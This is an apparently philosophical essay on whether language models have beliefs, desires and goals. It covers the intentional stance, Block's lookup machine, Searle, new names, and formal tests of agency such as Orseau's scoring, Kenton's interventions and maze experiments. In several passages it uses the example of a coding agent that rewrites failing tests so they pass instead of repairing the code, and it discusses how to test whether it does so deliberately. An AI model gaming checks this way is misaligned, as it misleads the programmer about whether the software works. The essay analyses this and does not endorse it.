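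Dennett advises taking the intentional stance only when it provides predictive power that the other stances can't feasibly provide. Interpretationists can say that the thermostat fails this test, because anyone can predict it from its dial. Or they can accept that it has beliefs but insist that those beliefs have very little content. A thermostat can't tell a room from a tank of water, or a boiler from anything else its switch might control. So, as Frankish reports, Dennett would not let us say that it believes the room is too hot, only that it believes something is too something. In *True Believers* he added that if engineers gave the device more senses and more ways of acting, fewer situations would fit its states, and its beliefs would become more specific.

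These answers conflict somewhat, since one of them denies the thermostat any beliefs. Granting it very thin beliefs fits better with Dennett's view that there is no principled line between real believers and things that are merely convenient to treat as believers. It is also less absurd than it first sounds, because saying that a thermostat has beliefs in this sense does not imply that it thinks about the weather.

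The lectern that "wants" to stay where it is poses less of a problem. Lederman and Mahowald discuss the similar case of an apple that falls because it "wants" to reach the ground. This explanation is easy to use, but it has no power, because nobody can say independently when the apple has this desire. Likewise, if the lectern wants to be at the centre of the civilised world, it should move when that centre shifts to another city. It doesn't, and we can save the hypothesis only by adding that the lectern doesn't know the centre has moved. Premise 1 therefore doesn't imply that lecterns have beliefs, or that everything people are inclined to describe in mental terms has them. An ancient animist who sincerely explained the apple's fall by its desires was wrong.

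### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could talk as well as a person for an hour. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the two have said so far and prints the next line. Treating the machine as if it had beliefs and desires would predict its replies as well as it predicts a person's. But Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all it does is look up stored lines.

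No one could build this machine. If a conversation is 500 words long and there are only two sensible choices for each word, the machine would have to store 2^500 conversations, or about 10^150. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Dennett thought this was a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the case. Block replied that premise 1 is meant as an account of what having a mind consists in, so even a merely possible counterexample would refute it.

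Lederman and Mahowald have a reply for a simpler machine, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. If ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, that person would think that beliefs and desires best explained the conversation. They would be mistaken, because explaining ELIZA as a look-up table also predicts its blunders. This reply doesn't work for Block's machine, which makes no blunders until the hour is up. An interpretationist can point out that the machine fails after that, but Block can always imagine a longer table.

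An interpretationist can accept that the machine would have beliefs, because the pattern in its conversation is as real as the pattern in anyone else's. Or she can add a condition on how a system produces its behaviour, for instance that it must not simply retrieve stored answers. The second option seems more plausible, but it means that good prediction is not enough, and someone has to look inside a system before crediting it with beliefs.

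*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, cites evidence against the view that language models are quite like Block's machine, storing a vast number of answers and extending them with shallow shortcuts. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on games of the board game Othello that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, and it played equally well in games that began with the fourth. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do a form of arithmetic. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as a table would. After much more training, it had learned a general method that also solved the new problems, and it had lost the parts that stored the answers. These are small networks trained on narrow tasks, so they don't show how much a large chatbot memorises, but they do show that training on examples can produce something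 other than a table.

### Borrowed meaning

John Searle's objection applies even to a machine that works out its answers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and producing perfect replies without understanding a word of Chinese. On his view, a computer's states are about the world only because people interpret them that way, just as a shopping list is about milk only because somebody wrote it or reads it that way. If he is right, people supply the meaning of a machine's "beliefs", however well those beliefs predict its behavior.

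Dennett's main reply to Searle was that human meaning is derived too, from natural selection. He asked readers to imagine a robot built to keep its sleeping owner alive for several centuries. It has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots, and its designer can't foresee most of what it will meet. Searle would have to say that the robot's goals are only derived from its owner's. But natural selection shaped human beings to carry their genes in much the same way, and we don't conclude that human thoughts are about nothing. Dennett argued that being designed shouldn't rule out real beliefs in the robot either.

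This reply works against the claim that something designed can't have meaning of its own. It works less well against Searle's positive view, that meaning depends on something brains do and programs don't. Anyone who accepts that view will reject premise 1, and more evidence about prediction won't change their mind.

### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald found a way to test the idea of borrowed meaning on language models. They first defend a version of it, on which a language model is a technology for passing on human culture, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a sentence about Shakespeare is also about Shakespeare because of its causal link to the sentence a person wrote, even if the page blew into a broken copier by accident.

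A language model writes sentences that nobody has written before, so it can't be borrowing the meaning of whole sentences. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it borrows the meanings of words from its training text, along with the way they combine into sentences that make sense. A program that picked words at random might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the result would be as meaningless as the same words formed in sand by the wind. A language model's sentences make sense because those in its training text did, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the library view can explain most of what a model writes.

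The view that a model's words get their reference from its training text has more trouble explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and state true facts about the person under that name. ChatGPT wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed. The name plainly seems to refer to Robespierre, but that reference can't have come from the training text, because nobody there called him Marion Starlight. In a second case, a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts, which are themselves new, and then describes the picture.

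Perhaps the names borrow their meaning from some other human being. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models that have had no such training also write meaningful text, and could probably coin names too.
- **The model's makers.** A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, and it means that temperature because its makers intended its numbers to work that way. But one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
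- **The user who typed the request.** If a random process happened to produce the same request, the reply would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** This is the most promising candidate, but it proves too much. If frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from them, and yet the frogs would not be speaking English.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the second candidate, arguing that a model's sentences can be true or false because of the intentions behind its design. The case of the two teams does not decisively refute this view, because it relies on readers sharing a judgment about an unusual example.

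On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for something. If models have intentions, they could do the same, and their use of new names is no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This supports the conclusion of the interpretationist argument without premise 1. They don't commit themselves to premise 1, but they think that people who accept it already have a good case for premise 2. For example, if someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will go on to say that Lu does research and reads French. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes what it was told. If its answers about Lu and everything else were wildly inconsistent, Lederman and Mahowald would withdraw the claim.

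The evidence from names is fairly weak. Someone could use a find-and-replace command to change "Robespierre" to "Marion Starlight" throughout an encyclopedia article, and the article would still be about Robespierre, although the command has no intentions. The person using the command does have intentions, so this is not a complete answer, but it suggests that the surrounding facts largely explain why the new name refers in the first case. The case of the picture is harder to explain away. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a simpler response, that the new names only seem to refer.

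In *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*, Lederman and Simon Goldstein assume premise 1, so on their view what ChatGPT wants depends on which desires best explain its behaviour.

### Whether the intentions exist

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning requires intentions, and conclude that what language models write has no meaning. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that, but most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners understood her differently.

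These intentions need not be conscious or put into words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and that her intention consists in one of those concepts leading her to speak. This definition depends on what happens inside the speaker, so it conflicts with premise 1. They argue that language models lack the internal states it requires. A model first breaks text into short strings of characters and gives each string a number, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind the writer meant. From then on the model only learns which numbers tend to follow which. The same sort of network can learn from brain scans or proteins, and when it learns from text, nothing in it marks the numbers as standing for words.

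Part of this argument oversimplifies the network. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a model converts each string into a list of numbers that at first contains nothing about the surrounding text, then revises the list layer by layer using the text that came before. By the later layers, "bat" can have different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This is the kind of internal difference that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say is missing. They could still reply that even the revised numbers are open to many interpretations, but the same would be true of a brain scan of Sita.

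Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the comparison between models and photocopiers. A community could have a language with the same sentences as English, used in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would be exactly like one trained on ours. They infer that models respond to the statistics of text, not to whether it makes sense. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks in both communities, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. They say the difference is that a copier leaves the author's text intact, whereas a model assembles a new one.

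People still learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the shape of Sita's sentence, we would read it as a sentence while knowing that the ant had said nothing. Pretending this about a chatbot is usually worthwhile because the most sensible interpretation of its text is so often true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can therefore accept that treating models as speakers works, which is something like premise 2, while rejecting premise 1.

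Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach the opposite conclusion, also without relying on premise 1. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers when someone asks for the capital of France. They then argue that ChatGPT must also have the other mental capacities, including beliefs and desires, based on assumptions about how these capacities depend on one another. They say they are not functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects.

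Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to sceptics. Some sceptics say that a language model is "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever answer that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might say that text prediction explains everything a model does. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who leaves understanding a question out of "everything" has assumed the conclusion. They also object to treating a model's mistakes as evidence that it has no mind, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and adults remember events that never happened.

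These replies answer some bad arguments against machine beliefs, but the positive argument depends on its first step, the observation that ChatGPT literally understands questions. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs will doubt this too, so the observation is unlikely to persuade them. People also readily attribute beliefs and desires to moving triangles, which is a reason not to treat such observations as established facts.

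### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly all theories explain belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They look for both, rather than choosing between deep and shallow theories.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for representations is strong. A network that learned Othello was trained only on lists of moves, without being given a board or the rules. Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activity carried information about the board. Because a probe can find information that a network never uses, Goldstein and Levinstein require representations both to carry information and to affect what the model does. The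 model must also reason with the representations in familiar ways, and their structure must mirror that of the things represented. Finally, the representations must result from a selection process, which training supplies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions.

An accurate map of a board is not a belief if nothing acts on it. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this definition, a model cannot have beliefs unless it also has goals.

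Coding agents provide the best evidence of goals. They divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. This behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's request. But Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user supplies the goal. The agents they describe begin each session with no memory of the last, so they don't form lasting beliefs. And training, the maker's standing instructions and the user's request all shape an agent's behaviour at once, and may not add up to a coherent set of desires.

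Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One possible answer is that each session involves a different agent with its own goals. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. This second answer needs independent support, because it could explain away almost any inconsistency. They conclude that the matter is open, which leaves premise 2 of the interpretationist argument undecided. They expect deep theories to be easier to test on language models, because researchers can examine everything inside a network but not everything inside a brain.

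### What a chatbot could want

Frankish accepts premise 1, at least for the sake of argument, because he wants to give language models their best chance of having minds. He tested the stance by asking ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see where he was married should go there. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By this standard, the model has millions of beliefs. In another trial it gave Paris as the location of the wedding, so the belief was not very firm.

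Under the intentional stance, we attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, but Frankish sees no needs that a language model could satisfy by informing or comforting anyone. It doesn't have to stay alive or get along with others. A chess computer likewise has no use for the pleasure or prestige of winning, and the simplest desire that explains its moves is a desire to play chess. Similarly, Frankish proposes that a chatbot has a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this account, ChatGPT said "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play the chat game and believed that this answer was a good move.

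On this account, chatbots therefore have many beliefs but only one goal, so they don't advise, warn or apologise, even when their words look exactly like advice. Frankish considers whether the goal might instead be to predict the next word, since engineers first train these models to do that. He rejects this because it wouldn't help us predict what chatbots say. To predict their answers about Balzac, we would have to attribute to them detailed beliefs about which words tend to follow which.

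His argument is persuasive for a system that only exchanges text, but his own reasoning suggests a different answer for an AI agent. He asks why we shouldn't say that people, too, are just playing the chat game, and replies that what people say is connected to much else that they do, and that we need many more desires to predict all of it. A coding agent also does more than talk. It edits files and runs programs, and whether it will fix a stubborn fault or rewrite the tests depends on whether it wants working software or only passing tests. We can't predict which it will do from a desire to give cooperative replies. If predictive usefulness justifies attributing a desire, then we are justified in attributing at least one more to the agent.

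Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, agrees that AI agents have purposes, and so differ from rocks and glaciers. But he argues these purposes come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own without being biological, and he already sees tiny hints of this.

This doesn't contradict premise 2. If the programmer can predict her agent from the goal she gave it, the fact that the goal was hers first doesn't make the prediction any worse. Premise 1 doesn't restrict where a desire can come from either. To turn Shea's distinction into an objection, a critic would have to add that a desire counts only if it originates with the system. Dennett's robot example was meant to show that this requirement would call human desires into question too. Without the requirement, the interpretationist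 can accept what Shea says and conclude that AI agents have desires, though not yet desires of their own.

A purpose can also come from outside the system even though nobody chose it. The programmer asked for passing tests because she wanted working software. If the agent rewrites the tests so that they pass, it is pursuing a goal that came from her words and its training, but neither she nor its makers wanted it to have that goal.

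## How to test whether an agent model beats a mechanical one

Suppose a programmer predicts that her coding agent will run the tests after its next edit, and it does. The rule "after every edit, run the tests" gives the same prediction without mentioning beliefs or goals, so her success doesn't show that treating the system as an agent helped. To show that, she would have to write down both an agent model and a mechanical one, then work out which gave the observed behaviour a higher probability.

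### Scoring two models on the same behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It treats a system as a box that receives an input and returns an output at each time step. A "device" description gives the outputs directly, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" description gives a goal, and the observer has to work out which outputs would serve it. The same system can be described both ways. The paper presents the device description as a version of Dennett's physical stance and leaves the design stance aside, but a rule about walls has little to do with physics and looks more like the design stance.

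The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal is the right one, so the calculation averages over many of each:

1. List the mechanical rules under consideration and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. For each rule, work out how probable it makes the observed outputs, given the inputs. The weighted average of these probabilities is *D*, the score of the device model.
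2. List the possible goals and weight them in the same way. For each goal, work out the best action at every step, and suppose that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over the possible values of ε and then over the goals. The result is *G*, the score of the agent model.
3. Treat the two models as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' rule. The probability that the system is an agent is then *G* / (*G* + *D*).

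Averaging keeps either side from winning by choosing a rule or goal after seeing the behaviour. For almost any behaviour, a list of a million rules will contain one that fits, but that rule had only a millionth of the weight before the behaviour occurred, so it adds little to *D*. Likewise, when the programmer explains each failure by finding a new goal for her agent, that goal gets less weight the longer the list she chose it from.

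### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent model had four goals, one for each balloon. In the device model, a rule determines the next move from the triangle's last move and what is directly in front of it. With 24 such situations and four moves, there are 4^24 possible rules, or about 280 trillion, before allowing for errors. The researchers chose the triangle's paths, so the results show how the calculation evaluates a path but can't show what sort of system produced it.

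The scores below are negative natural logarithms of *D* and *G*, so a lower score is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
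| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

(For the path along the walls, the paper also gives a figure that implies odds of only about 30 million to 1. The two don't agree, but both favour the device.)

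The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the straight route to the magenta one. It is longer, so the agent and mechanical models can differ on more steps, and Orseau and colleagues point out that the blue balloon is hard to reach. The agent model can beat the mechanical one even if the system isn't very rational.

These large odds depend heavily on what went into the two lists. When the triangle changed goals halfway, the agent model won only because the researchers had allowed for goal changes. Without that option, its score was 92.14, and the odds were about a trillion to 1 for the device. Similarly, a goal of avoiding walls might explain the wall-following path, but nobody tested it because the agent model included only balloons as goals.

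Another limitation is that the calculation assumes one of the two models is right. On the random path, giving each of the four possible moves equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which beats both models. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

### A robot and a lamp

The numbers in this example are invented and small enough to check by hand. A robot on a track can step left or right. A lamp stands to its right, and the robot takes ten steps to the right.

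In the agent model, the robot either seeks the lamp or avoids it, with probability ½ each, and steps in the direction it prefers with probability 0.9. The probability of ten steps to the right is then ½ × 0.9^10 + ½ × 0.1^10, or 0.174. In the mechanical model, the robot has a fixed bias and steps right with probability *p*, where every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability of the same ten steps is then the average of *p*^10 over those values, which is 1/11, or 0.091. The odds for the agent model are only 1.9 to 1, since a robot whose motor pulls to the right would have done the same thing.

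Now someone moves the lamp to the left, and the robot takes ten steps to the left. The agent model gives all twenty steps a probability of about ½ × 0.9^20, or 0.061. The fixed-bias model gives them only about one in 3.9 million, the average of *p*^10 × (1 − *p*)^10, because no single bias makes ten steps each way likely. The odds in favor of the agent model rise to about 236,000 to 1.

A defender of the mechanical view can improve the rule by giving the robot one bias when the lamp is on the right and a separate one when it is on the left. The rule now gives the twenty steps a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121, and the odds fall to about 7 to 1. Moving the lamp to new positions would help the agent model, because the rule needs a new bias fitted for each position, while the agent model already predicts how the robot will move. Each new position multiplies the odds by about 3.8, so after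 four positions in total they would be about 108 to 1.

An even better rule is that the robot steps toward the light with some fixed probability. That probability is the only thing the rule has to learn. The rule gives the twenty steps a probability of 1/21, which cuts the odds to 1.3 to 1. Moving the lamp along the track will never distinguish this rule from the goal of reaching the lamp, because both predict the same step every time. A test that could distinguish them would need a track on which the robot has to take a few steps away from the lamp before it can reach it.

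So an observer can learn a great deal about a system by changing its situation, and very little without doing so. But a test can only show that an agent model beats the mechanical models someone thought to compare it with, and a richer mechanical model may do nearly as well.

### How far a mechanical rule can go

Richer rules take longer to describe. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. This network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. It only reacts to the position on the board, so a mechanical description is possible, but it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter. They place the thermostat right on the boundary, since its rule and its goal are about equally short.

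This suggests weighting every rule by its length, so that a rule that takes *n* binary digits to write as a computer program gets a weight of 2^−*n*. Orseau and colleagues consider a device model that contains every rule a computer could follow, weighted this way. This model also contains every agent, because a program that works out the best way to reach a goal and then does it is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. Describing an agent as a device takes only the *c* extra digits needed to write the planning part, so the odds for the agent model can never rise above 2^*c* to 1, however long anyone watches.

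One remedy Orseau and colleagues suggest is to penalise a rule for its running time as well as its length, so that a device model gets a larger penalty if it contains a hidden planner. But the agent model then has an unfair advantage, because its own planning isn't penalised, and everything may start to look like an agent. They propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. Leaving out the planning is also a problem in practice. An observer who says that AlphaGo wants to win has a short description, but she can't use it to predict AlphaGo's moves unless she can work out which moves win.

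### One behaviour, many agents

Other researchers ask what it would mean to treat a system as if it were an agent, which they call "as-if agency", without deciding whether real agency requires something more. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) start with an observer who knows everything about a system's outward behaviour, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer invents an environment for the system and an event that counts as success. If no other behaviour would give a better chance of at least one success in that environment, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants that success. The invented environment can differ from the real one because the system may have false beliefs.

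This definition is easy to satisfy. McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such interpretation, possibly a trivial one, and usually has many. They also show that for any system that always responds to the same history in the same way, there is an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof uses a very artificial environment in which any other behaviour would make success permanently impossible, so even a rock can be interpreted as an agent that believes moving would make it fail.

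Even interpretations that aren't artificial can be hard to choose between. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system needs to succeed at least once. On its first move, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y. In room X, action A would bring a second success. In room Y, only action B brings success. The system can't tell which room it is in or whether it has succeeded. Its best choice is B, because a second success is worth nothing and only B can help if the first move failed.

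An observer who sees the system choose B could say that it believes it is in room Y. She could equally say that it thinks room X is much more likely but cares only about its first success. Both accounts fit everything the system does from then on. The beliefs in the two accounts differ widely, but only because the goals differ too.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, says that these results call into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. The results do rule out the simple test of whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal and some set of beliefs, because no behaviour could fail it.

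Instead of using that test, Orseau and colleagues fix the environment, list the goals and give each a weight. The rock's goal of doing exactly what it does would be missing from a list of four balloons. On a list that gives less weight to goals with longer descriptions, it would carry very little weight, since describing the goal takes at least as long as describing the behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't invalidate their calculation, but it shows that the result depends on the limits someone sets on the list of goals.

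McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. It identifies which interpretations are consistent with a system's behaviour but doesn't rank them. They suspect the solution is to study systems with limited memory or computing power. The framework also can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. That difference would matter when predicting a system's delays and mistakes, because using the second belief takes some arithmetic.

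### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make intervention part of the definition of an agent. They say agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

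The paper illustrates the test with a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Trying to go right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time, so the mouse should try to go right.

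An experimenter can now change either probability, giving the mouse enough trials to notice. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. If the cheese is still usually on the right, but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way more often than not, it should set off to the left to end up on the right. A mouse with a habit of going right would keep setting off to the right in both cases.

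The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. She makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, then varies the ice again. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies the agents in a system, under assumptions that include agents always choosing the best option and learning of every change.

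They make two criticisms of Orseau's calculation. When a system has only one or two possible behaviours, the description of what it does is already too short for a goal to shorten it. And because the calculation uses only what the system actually does, it may classify something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe. The second criticism is fair if the observer only watches. If she moves the lamp and includes the results, as in the example above, the calculation also covers interventions, though it doesn't require them.

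Under Kenton's definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error and are then frozen. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the finished system generally does not.

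A language model's makers freeze it after training, but a running instance can still respond to what it reads. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because one can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. One can do the same with a coding agent. Suppose it has been rewriting failing tests so that they pass. The programmer could tell it that a separate system will restore the original tests before checking its work. If the agent stops rewriting the tests and repairs the code, it was rewriting them in order to pass. If it keeps rewriting them, a habit explains its behaviour better than a goal, provided it understood the message.

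The answer also depends on which quantities the experimenter includes. If she leaves the cheese out of her model of the mouse, the algorithm will classify being on the right-hand square as something the mouse wants for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a quantity counts as a goal depends on what the experimenter chooses to measure.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives a yes or no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure. The measure, which follows Dennett, is how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random.

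To do this, they need to know what a goal predicts for systems that pursue it with less than perfect skill. For each level of success, they choose the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the system. For a single decision, the probability of each action is then proportional to exp(β × *U*), where *U* is the utility to be expected from the action and β measures how rational the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The measure uses whichever value of β predicts the system best:

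goal-directedness = average of [ln(probability the model gives the chosen action) − ln(1 / number of actions)], added up over all decisions.

Another mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese gets the same score, because always avoiding it is no more likely to happen by chance than always finding it.

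MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid, four squares by ten, where the system has to reach a corner while wind sometimes pushes it toward a cliff. As they made the system's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for reaching the target fell, even though the system always took the best route, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system is aiming for it. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The system was heading for the nearest target squares, so that narrower goal predicted its moves better than the official one.

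The measure has a serious weakness as a test of the agential stance, because it compares the agent model with random guessing and not with a mechanical rule. If the robot on the track takes the ten steps needed to reach a lamp on its right, it gets the maximum score of 10 × ln 2, about 6.9. A simple bias to the right explains those steps almost as well, but that doesn't lower the score. A high score shows that the goal captures a pattern in the behaviour, but not whether something simpler captures it too.

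The measure also cannot distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a result only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for goal-directedness toward the step as toward the result. Kenton's mouse would therefore score at least as high for wanting to be on the right-hand square as for wanting cheese, and Kenton's further experiment is needed to show which it wants.

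MacDermott and colleagues warn that the measure is not very informative about the text a language model writes. As with the rock, any system with fixed responses counts as maximally goal-directed if the list of goals is long enough to include performing exactly the actions it performs. They avoid this problem by measuring goals for states of the world outside the system, which for a language model means giving it something to do besides writing. They also mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative.

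### Tests on language-model agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, mazes to solve. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. The mazes ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floors to dense walls. The researchers compared each step with the best one available.

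The model made more mistakes in bigger mazes and in those with more walls. Its performance showed no statistically significant change when the researchers reflected or rotated a maze or swapped the start with the goal, none of which affects the difficulty. They concluded that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, but a rule such as "tend to go right and down" would have done badly on many of the altered mazes.

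The most revealing tests involved keys. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its steps were optimal, as someone would predict by supposing that it wanted to reach the goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. Something that wanted only to reach the goal would ignore the now useless key, but the model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken steps were toward it. In a third maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than it did without a key there (71% against 76%).

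The goal of reaching the target square therefore predicts most of what the model does in the first two mazes, but not its pull toward keys. One could explain this pull as a second goal, or mechanically, as a result of learning from text in which keys are nearly always there for someone to pick up. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Kenton's method suggests giving the model a reason to avoid the key, for instance by telling it that picking up the key ends the attempt in failure, and seeing whether the pull disappears.

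Arghal and colleagues compared the model with a perfect maze-solver but not with a mechanical alternative. On a floor without walls, a rule that always steps closer to the goal also performs perfectly, so good results there are not evidence of planning. Mazes with many walls can distinguish such a rule from a planner, and the model did worse in them.

They also point out that failure is ambiguous. A model may take a wrong step because it isn't pursuing the goal, or because it can't work out how to reach it. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues (2025), whose results they summarise, first measured what a model can do, then how fully it uses those abilities when it has a goal. They found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance and carries over from one task to another.

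A wrong step may also be sensible given a false belief. Arghal and colleagues report that Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved strict limits on what anyone can infer about a system's goals from its behaviour when its picture of the world differs from the world. Arghal and colleagues therefore looked for that picture inside the model. Using probes, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network, they recovered a rough map of where the model was and where the goal lay. The model's steps were broadly consistent with this map, but the map is so coarse that many different steps would have been consistent with it. A sharper map would let researchers test whether the model acts rationally on what it represents, even when the representation is wrong.

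## Whether attributed beliefs predict what language models do

Suppose a language model tells a doctor that a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease. If it is useful to say that the model believes this, the belief should also predict the model's other answers about the patient, such as whether she should have a test or whether a bet on the diagnosis is worth taking. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers in this way. They inferred the number from some of the model's answers about a case and used it to predict the rest, without looking inside the network.

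This number is a latent variable, meaning that researchers don't observe it but infer it because it accounts for several observations at once. Similarly, an examiner might infer a student's ability from ten answers and use it to predict the eleventh.

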